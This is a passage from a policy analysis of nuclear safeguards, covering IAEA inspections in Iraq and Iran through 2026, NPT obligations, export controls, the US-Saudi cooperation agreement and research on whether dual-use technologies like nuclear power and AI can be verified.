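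Taking stock every month reduces the standard deviation of the balance to about 7 kg, ignoring the plutonium still in the pipes, and raises the chance of noticing 8 kg taken in a single month to about a third. But a thief could take the same amount over a year by removing two-thirds of a kilogram a month, which is harder to notice. Repeated weighing also does not average out the error from a scale that always reads slightly low.

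In 2005, operators at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for months. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, all of which was still inside the building. The leak showed how much plutonium can go missing in a large plant before the accounts make the loss obvious. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring of the tanks. Their task is far easier in a country that leaves its plutonium in spent fuel, because they can count the fuel assemblies.

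### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

All of these methods begin with what a country has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors went to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year to count the fuel of its research reactors. They found nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and within months they had uncovered a large weapons programme. Iraqi engineers had built electromagnetic separators, as the United States had in the Second World War, and were developing centrifuges. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had never entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

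The declared fuel was at risk too. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the HEU from this fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and found all of it in place, and the war stopped the project. Because inspections were six months apart, Iraq might have extracted the uranium before anyone noticed.

Before 1992, an IAEA provision called Code 3.1 required a country to describe a new facility only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version requires the country to do so as soon as it decides to build. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. The more than 140 countries that have it in force must declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site.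 Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take swabs, which the IAEA calls complementary access.

The protocol allows the agency to draw the broader conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any the country might have failed to declare. But inspectors still cannot go wherever they want, and a small centrifuge plant in an ordinary industrial building would still be hard to find without a tip from an intelligence service.

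Inspectors used these powers in Iran, which was applying the protocol provisionally. In 2020, they took environmental samples at one of two suspect sites and arranged to visit the other, according to Crisis Group. They detected man-made uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared. The IAEA board later complained that Iran had given no technically credible explanation, in a resolution quoted in FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

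### Iran, 2025 to 2026

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. Two months later it openly began enriching uranium to 60%. The EU told the IAEA board in 2026 that there was "no credible civilian justification" for this level. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes how inspectors continued to measure the product and how Iran announced in November 2024, after a critical board resolution, that it would quadruple monthly output.

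On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that morning. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

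The last detailed figures for Iran's stockpile are for the day the bombing began. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which contained about 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Iran also had some 6,000 kg enriched to up to 5%, but that amounted to only about four significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% uranium and estimated the rest from operating records. Those 8 kg were about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA knew this stock very well until the strikes.

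The IAEA has not been able to verify any of it since. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn (2025). Iran terminated the agreement in November, after another board resolution. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

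By February 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA and Western powers believed that most of the 60% stock had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency once more halted its work there.

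Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June, but that month the IAEA board recorded that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify. An interim deal between Washington and Tehran briefly seemed to allow verification to resume. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran replied that this would happen only after a final agreement, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported.

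No final agreement had followed by late November 2026. In its newest report, dated 13 November, the agency again said it had no access to the bombed sites. The latest inspection at Bushehr, whose reactor burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, took place on 12–15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally verify HEU every month, but they had not seen Iran's for seventeen months. The agency also does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the modified Code 3.1, Iran should have described the plant when it decided to build it. The IAEA can no longer determine how much enriched uranium Iran has, how many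 centrifuges it has, or whether they are running, all of which are needed to estimate breakout time.

Iran says inspections of the bombed sites have not resumed because of the attacks. In November it told other IAEA members that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that nothing technical prevents inspectors from reaching the sites, and accused Iran of stonewalling.

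Iran's fear is reasonable, since the United States has bombed its plants and threatens to do so again. But the IAEA maintains that a country may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the visits to Bushehr show that some inspection is possible even during a war. The longer Iran refuses, the harder it will be to prove that nothing is missing. Inspectors will have to dig out and remeasure whatever is left. A significant quantity is contained in 42 kg of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If the total is short by that much, inspectors may be unable to tell whether the missing uranium was lost in the rubble or removed.

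### What happens after a warning

Inspectors who find a breach, or cannot rule one out, report it to the IAEA's board of 35 countries, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Inspectors cannot seize uranium or shut down a plant, so any preventive effect comes from fear of how other governments will respond.

The IAEA aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within one month, but its board took almost fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant. Although the agency's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance, the board put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to change course, as the sponsors of the referral acknowledge in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

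When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China, which can both veto Council action, voted against the referral this time, and such action is unlikely according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access at a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspectors were still waiting for access a month later.

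Much of the danger in Iran had also built up openly. The 60% uranium was declared material in declared plants, so inspectors had no diversion of it to detect. They could only report each quarter that the stock had grown and the breakout time had shortened. Israel and the United States responded with strikes in June 2025 that destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be running. Iran probably needs longer to make a bomb than it did before the strikes, but inspectors cannot now say how much longer.

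## Treaty duties, supply controls and how well the nuclear separation has held

Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60% exceeded no limit in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because the treaty doesn't limit enrichment. Countries that sell nuclear technology have added their own conditions, mainly to stop customers from acquiring enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### The exchange in the treaty

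Until 1953 the United States tried to stop the bomb from spreading by refusing to share most nuclear technology, even with Britain, which had helped to develop it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers instead give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for civilian work. That agency, the IAEA, never supplied much. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt directly with friendly countries, and within a few years the United States had signed dozens of agreements that provided research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise of peaceful use. Some of these promises were never inspected. When inspectors did check, they usually looked only at what the supplier had delivered, so a country could build a second reactor and keep them out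 of it.

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Under Article II, a country without nuclear weapons agrees not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material it produces itself. Every party also agrees to export such material, and the equipment for making it, only where safeguards will apply. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

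The treaty's duty to keep civilian and military nuclear programmes apart binds only countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand over bombs or help others make them, and they voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian plants. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea has left. All nine nuclear-armed countries can therefore mix civilian and military work, except where a supplier has attached conditions to a particular import.

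Governments also disagree about how much Article IV permits. Iran and many developing countries read it as a right to enrich uranium, but the United States has long refused to recognise that right. The article does not mention any specific technology, and nobody accuses Brazil, Germany or Japan of a breach for running enrichment plants under inspection. A country can therefore come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty, as long as it declares its nuclear activities and does not start to manufacture a weapon. Miller (2017) notes that a government can use the treaty as cover.

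### The exemption for submarine fuel

The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material. In the late 1960s, several countries without nuclear weapons thought they might want nuclear-powered ships, so the standard safeguards agreement lets a country remove nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while the material fuels a submarine. The country must first agree on arrangements with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in a weapon. Inspectors then lose their usual access because navies keep their reactors secret.

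No country used this exemption for half a century, but Australia and Brazil are now negotiating arrangements under it. Brazil plans to fuel a submarine with uranium from its own enrichment plants. Australia plans to buy American submarines and then build a British design, under the AUKUS pact of 2021. British and American submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and outside analysts estimate that each vessel holds around 200 kg, or about seven significant quantities.

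Australia says that its submarine reactors will arrive as welded units that need no refuelling, and that it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. Removing the uranium would wreck the submarine, and Australia has no plant to turn the fuel into metal for a bomb. These are good reasons not to worry much about Australia, but they do not apply to a country that makes its own submarine fuel, and that country could cite the same exemption. A submarine's reactor is also part of a weapon, so the best-known barrier between peaceful and military nuclear energy allows a coercive use as long as it involves no nuclear explosive.

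### India's 1974 test and the suppliers' response

India's case showed that a promise of peaceful use offers little protection without inspections. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor used as a moderator. India promised both countries that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither country insisted on inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India needed no enrichment plant, and its engineers could remove the fuel early enough to get weapons-grade plutonium. They extracted the plutonium at India's own reprocessing plant and exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

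The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word. The phrase was less strange then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosives for excavation, and Article V of the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of such explosions with other countries. But the same explosive could be used to dig a harbour or destroy one, and Canada had told India before the test that it saw no difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon. India's two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, which were under IAEA safeguards, played no part in the test.

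Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters began to meet in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1978 they published a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members would export only under safeguards. The United States went further that year and began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself (Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The NSG adopted the same rule in 1992. During the 1970s, American officials also blocked exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them.

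Pakistan still acquired nuclear weapons. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan bought the parts from European companies, many of which broke no export rules. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier rules are weakest against a country that can make its own equipment. Kemp, one of the scientists in the HALEU dispute, has shown that a country with modest technical skills can build centrifuges itself, and Miller adds that most countries that did so went undetected at the time.

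### The dispute over the Saudi agreement

American companies cannot sell reactors or fuel to a country until it has signed a cooperation agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The law sets nine conditions, listed in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A customer without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on its whole programme. It must guard the material, get American consent before enriching or reprocessing it, and keep it out of weapons and every other military use. The ban on military use has an exception for cooperation with nuclear-weapon states. If the customer explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of everything supplied.

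Congress has usually wanted more than the law requires. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes a "gold standard" under which the customer also adopts the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, and gives up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates gave up both in its 2009 agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 meets neither part of that standard. It begins with a two-year joint study of enrichment. If the two governments then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5% and, after a further study, to 20%. Reaching 20% takes nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges. Davenport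 cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the joint study came out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

The U.S.-Saudi deal has a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no right to follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere, and Iraq hid its programme by working outside the sites under inspection. The limit matters more than usual here because the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb "as soon as possible".

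The deal is also hard to reconcile with a rule that the United States promoted. Since 2011 the NSG has asked its 48 members to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. The rule is not binding, and it allows other "appropriate safeguards agreements" for countries moving toward an Additional Protocol. The bilateral arrangement might qualify on a generous reading, but nothing in the agreement commits Saudi Arabia to adopt an Additional Protocol.

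Energy Secretary Chris Wright maintains that the agreement upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which also promises American jobs and exports. Supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise supply the kingdom with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association replies that both countries belong to the NSG and that neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology despite years of cooperation. That is a fair answer about the past, but it becomes less reassuring once Washington has made an exception for its own customer, as the association warns in *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

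According to the nuclear news agency NucNet, President Trump wrote that the deal does not allow enrichment and that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. It does not itself authorise enrichment, but it lays out how the two governments could.

Trump sent the US-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both chambers pass a resolution to block it, which Trump could veto. At the start of December, two Democratic senators expected the Senate to vote on a blocking resolution within days, but it was unlikely to pass both chambers, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement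 will come into force later in December. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still attach conditions to the agreement or obstruct it.

### North Korea's exit

A country can also leave the treaty under Article X, on three months' notice, if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. By then it had secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium and started building a reprocessing plant. American intelligence had spotted the reactor in 1982, two years into construction, and took another two years to recognise its purpose. When IAEA inspectors analysed samples, they found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Miller estimates the amount was probably enough for one or two bombs.

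North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme, and an American-led consortium began building it a power station. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

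Other governments have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the treaty provides no penalty for it. A country can use its years of membership to learn and build, then leave and keep what it has learned and built. But North Korea is a poor example of a power programme that turned into a weapons programme, because satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines at its reactors, and the consortium never finished the power station.

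### Whether civilian programmes lead to weapons

Political scientists have used statistics to study how often civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons, because individual cases cannot show this. Their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that assistance makes a bomb cheaper. It trains scientists and gives a government reason to think that a weapons programme would work, so the government may start one in response to a threat it would otherwise have tolerated. For example, more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United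 States before India's 1974 nuclear test. Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) extended the analysis and found the same pattern when he looked only at nuclear power agreements.

Miller asked whether countries with power reactors start weapons programmes more often than countries without them. He counted each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation, and recorded whether the country began to pursue weapons the following year. The third column gives the number of programmes begun, calculated from his rates.

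| Country's situation that year | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Operating reactors make no visible difference to how often countries start weapons programmes. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with reactors start them at more than twice the rate of those without, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to attempt. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high with a power programme as without one,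 while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. He ran nine versions of the analysis, with different definitions and controls. The estimated effect of a power programme was negative in seven of them and was not statistically significant in any.

This test is weak because it rests on so few cases. Before Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the result for reactors under construction was close to statistical significance, but it was no longer close once Iran alone was dropped. The data are evidence against nuclear power strongly pushing states towards the bomb, but they are too thin to rule out a modest effect. They also do not show that nuclear power prevents proliferation, as some of its advocates have claimed, citing the paper. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, rightly objects to that claim. It also points to South Korea, where the power programme gave the government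 a reason to seek reprocessing technology while it was secretly pursuing weapons.

Among countries that had already decided to seek a bomb, having a power programme made little difference to whether they succeeded. Four of the nine countries with a power programme got a bomb, as did three of the eight without. If North Korea is counted as having had a power programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven, but that larger difference could also easily arise by chance.

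Fuhrmann and Miller differ mainly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, which may cover a research reactor, a training course or a power station that nobody builds. Miller counts power reactors that a country is running or building. CIRUS, a research reactor, is central to Fuhrmann's argument but falls outside Miller's measure. Miller names seven countries that sought weapons without a power programme: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. All but China and Israel are also in Fuhrmann's data as countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began a reactor. The same governments can therefore support Fuhrmann's finding as recipients of assistance and Miller's as countries without nuclear energy.

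Some of Fuhrmann's correlation may reflect reverse causation, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements first. Even then, the supplier would be providing nuclear assistance to a government that wants a bomb.

Both findings can be true. Knowledge, research reactors and especially reprocessing and enrichment plants bring a country closer to a bomb, and a power station adds little to them. Miller thinks a power programme even makes a bomb harder to get, because it attracts spies and inspectors and relies on supplies that other governments can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the NSG. A government that wants a bomb may do better to avoid power stations and build in secret, as Israel did.

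In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Miller warns that this leverage shrinks as the American nuclear industry declines. That is probably the best argument for selling reactors to Saudi Arabia, since a customer that depends on American fuel has a lot to lose. But it is a poor argument for helping Saudi Arabia enrich its own uranium, which would make it less dependent on that fuel.

### Power stations that serve arsenals

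Countries that already have nuclear weapons never had to separate civilian from military uses, and several began by combining them. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 as the first industrial-scale nuclear power station, mainly produced plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a by-product.

The clearest present-day case is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Modern American warheads contain a few grams of it to increase their yield. Half of any supply decays in about twelve years, so the stock needs constant replacement. Since 2003 the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee has made replacement tritium while selling electricity to ordinary customers. Its operators load rods containing lithium into the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium, and a government plant in South Carolina extracts the gas. France announced in 2024 that it would use its Civaux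 power station in the same way.

The arrangement breaks no treaty, and its defenders note that the federal government owns Watts Bar and that nobody can make a fission bomb from tritium alone. American law has barred the use of commercial reactors' plutonium in weapons since 1983, but the ban does not cover tritium. The only real restriction comes from foreign enrichment companies, which sell to the United States on condition of peaceful use. The government therefore fuels its tritium production with uranium free of such conditions, and cites the need for this uranium as a reason to build a new enrichment plant of its own.

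Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex think civilian and military nuclear programmes are much more closely linked. In *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures* (2018), they argue that weapon states keep paying for expensive nuclear power partly because it sustains the engineers, research and suppliers that nuclear submarines need. If so, electricity customers unknowingly pay for part of a military programme. Some of their evidence comes from the industry. Rolls-Royce, which makes Britain's submarine reactors, argued in 2017 that building small civilian reactors would relieve the defence ministry of part of the burden of maintaining skills. In 2020, President Macron told French nuclear workers that without civilian nuclear power there is no military nuclear power, and vice versa.

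However, companies and politicians seeking public money have an interest in exaggerating such links. Finland and South Korea have built reactors in recent years without having nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines, so energy supply and climate policy can be reason enough. Britain opened no new nuclear power station after 1995 but kept building submarines. Stirling and Johnstone can reply that this long gap is what made British officials worry about skills. Their evidence supports the claim that military needs add to the case for nuclear power in a few countries, though it cannot show how much. Most of what moves between the civilian and military sides is people and contracts, which safeguards have never covered.

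India is the only nuclear-armed state to have negotiated a formal separation of its civilian and military nuclear facilities. In return for access to foreign fuel and reactors, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards and kept the other eight outside. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group then exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear facilities. Critics complained that imported fuel for the 14 reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The plan separates the facilities well enough, but it does little to stop civilian imports from indirectly helping the military programme.

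### The 2026 Review Conference

Countries without nuclear weapons have long objected to these unequal duties, and they press the complaint at the conference that reviews the NPT every five years or so. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one, and the last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

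The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts. According to the United Nations, he cut criticism of growing arsenals and a call to stop producing bomb material, and reduced a long passage on Iran to one disputed paragraph declaring that Iran may never seek nuclear weapons. Disagreement over Iran still prevented consensus, and he never put the text to a decision. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the conference hostage, and Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his own. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), both the war and the weapon states' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament inhibited progress.

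Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure has no immediate legal effect, since the duties under Articles II and III do not depend on a closing document. But it makes countries without nuclear weapons less willing to accept anything stricter, such as a compulsory Additional Protocol, while they see nothing in return under Article VI. The next conference is not until 2031.

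### How much is physics and how much is politics

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons also have nuclear power stations. About two dozen other countries have power stations but no weapons, and most of these have no enrichment or reprocessing plant. They face a physical barrier to making a bomb, since their fuel cannot produce a nuclear explosion and they would need years to build a plant that could turn it into material that can. But they often lack such plants for political or commercial reasons. South Korea and Taiwan wanted reprocessing in the 1970s but gave it up under American pressure. Others never tried because buying fuel from abroad was cheaper.

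Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have enrichment plants, and Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities. Japan therefore faces almost no physical barrier to obtaining bomb material. It still has no bomb because it does not want one, has an American guarantee of protection, and would lose a great deal if inspectors caught it trying to build one.

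Most of the restraint therefore comes from politics. The physical difficulty of making bomb material mainly causes delay and limits the number of plants that need watching, but political controls would be far harder without it. Suppliers can agree on a trigger list because only a few kinds of equipment produce bomb material, and a similar exchange for AI would need comparable items to list. India and North Korea both had their own reprocessing plants before they tested, which left only political barriers. India had never agreed to inspections at CIRUS, and North Korea expelled its inspectors.

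## Why a narrow technology can be inspected and a pervasive one resists it

Inspectors who check whether a country is keeping an agreement usually learn other things as well. At an enrichment plant, they learn mostly about enriching uranium, so a government can admit them without exposing its army or the rest of its economy. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that this helps explain why countries accepted nuclear inspections. They expect arms control for AI to fail because AI is used so widely that inspections would expose too much else.

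Their theory starts from a government's trade-off between getting enough information to catch the other side cheating and protecting secrets that would help an enemy or a competitor. A technology's distinguishability determines how much checking an agreement needs, and its integration into the armed forces and the economy determines how much damage the checking does.

### The two dimensions and the test

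Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship has guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, but a weapon and a vaccine laboratory may use the same microbe.
- Development pathway: military and civilian versions may need different factories and methods, or the same ones.
- Deployment pattern: by the 1970s the superpowers kept many long-range missiles in underground silos, while space rockets stood on open launch pads.
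- Conversion speed: the longer a civilian asset takes to convert, the longer others have to notice.

Integration depends on the range of a technology's uses and on its marginal cost, the cost of making or using one more unit. Cheaper technologies spread further. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. Artillery, for example, is everywhere in armies, but civilians use it mainly to control avalanches. When a technology is widely used, its inspectors can also learn about other equipment that uses it or sits near it. Inspectors checking a commercial drone factory for armed drones might learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

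The two dimensions give four combinations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| Pervasive use | Inspections are risky, but states can watch from outside or restrict visits (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

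To test this, Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 armament technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes. In all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, states had some agreement limiting it, though in three of them the victors of a war had imposed it. Where the technology was hard to distinguish, states had agreements in only four of the 11 episodes. These were three of the six episodes with narrow technologies and one of the five with pervasive ones.

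These figures support distinguishability much better than integration. States have agreements on three of the six narrow technologies and one of the five in the dead zone, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three. The gap also depends on where Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons. They rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, narrow in the armed forces and pervasive in the civilian economy. Yet they group chemistry with the narrow technologies and put biotechnology in the dead zone. Each placement fits the outcome, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not, but identical ratings cannot explain why the outcomes differ. If chemistry were in the dead zone too, states would have agreements on two of the six technologies there and two of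 the five narrow ones, and the gap would nearly disappear.

Other ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, but treat the lack of one on hypersonic vehicles as neutral. They would reply that they rely more on records of negotiators' concerns than on counts of agreements. In the chemical case, those records show companies pressing for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

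The companies got some of those limits, and the inspections went ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the chemical regime as a partial model for AI because that regime ranks substances by risk and combines routine inspections with challenge inspections, which a member can request at a site it suspects. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but inspectors can still take a sample and test it for traces of nerve agent. A pervasive industry can therefore accept inspections if the inspectors have something specific to look for and the company can hide the rest. That would be harder to arrange for AI because inspectors would mostly need to see what the computers were doing.

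### Nuclear technology as hard to distinguish but narrow

Vaynman and Volpe rate the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology, meaning the capacity to produce fissile material, as hard to distinguish on all four attributes. A weapons programme can use the same plants as a power programme, follow the same path until its last stage and look the same from outside. Conversion to weapons use also gets faster as fissile material accumulates. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Four years later, a senior American official observed that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities but could seldom tell what went on inside without inspecting them.

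According to Vaynman and Volpe, countries could accept such inspections because nuclear technology is narrow. Nuclear weapons are used mainly for deterrence and reactors mainly for electricity, and both are usually separate from other military and industrial sites. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about danger to West Germany's other forces. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

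This explanation fits the exemption for submarine fuel well, since inspecting a naval reactor would expose more than nuclear secrets. It fits Iran's present refusal less well, because Iran fears that inspections would expose the nuclear sites themselves to another attack. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspections can help an enemy choose nuclear targets. They consider the risk modest because it does not extend to a country's other forces, but that does little to reassure a country whose nuclear plants have already been bombed.

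### Whether enrichment makes nuclear technology separable

Many comparisons with AI treat civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as separable. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions. On dual use, Dasdan labels nuclear technology "Separable (enrichment)" and AI "Inseparable", because monitoring enrichment allows some verification, whereas the same AI models, training methods and hardware serve both uses. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI, builds on Vaynman and Volpe's theory but still says nuclear technology has "clear delineations" between weapons and power.

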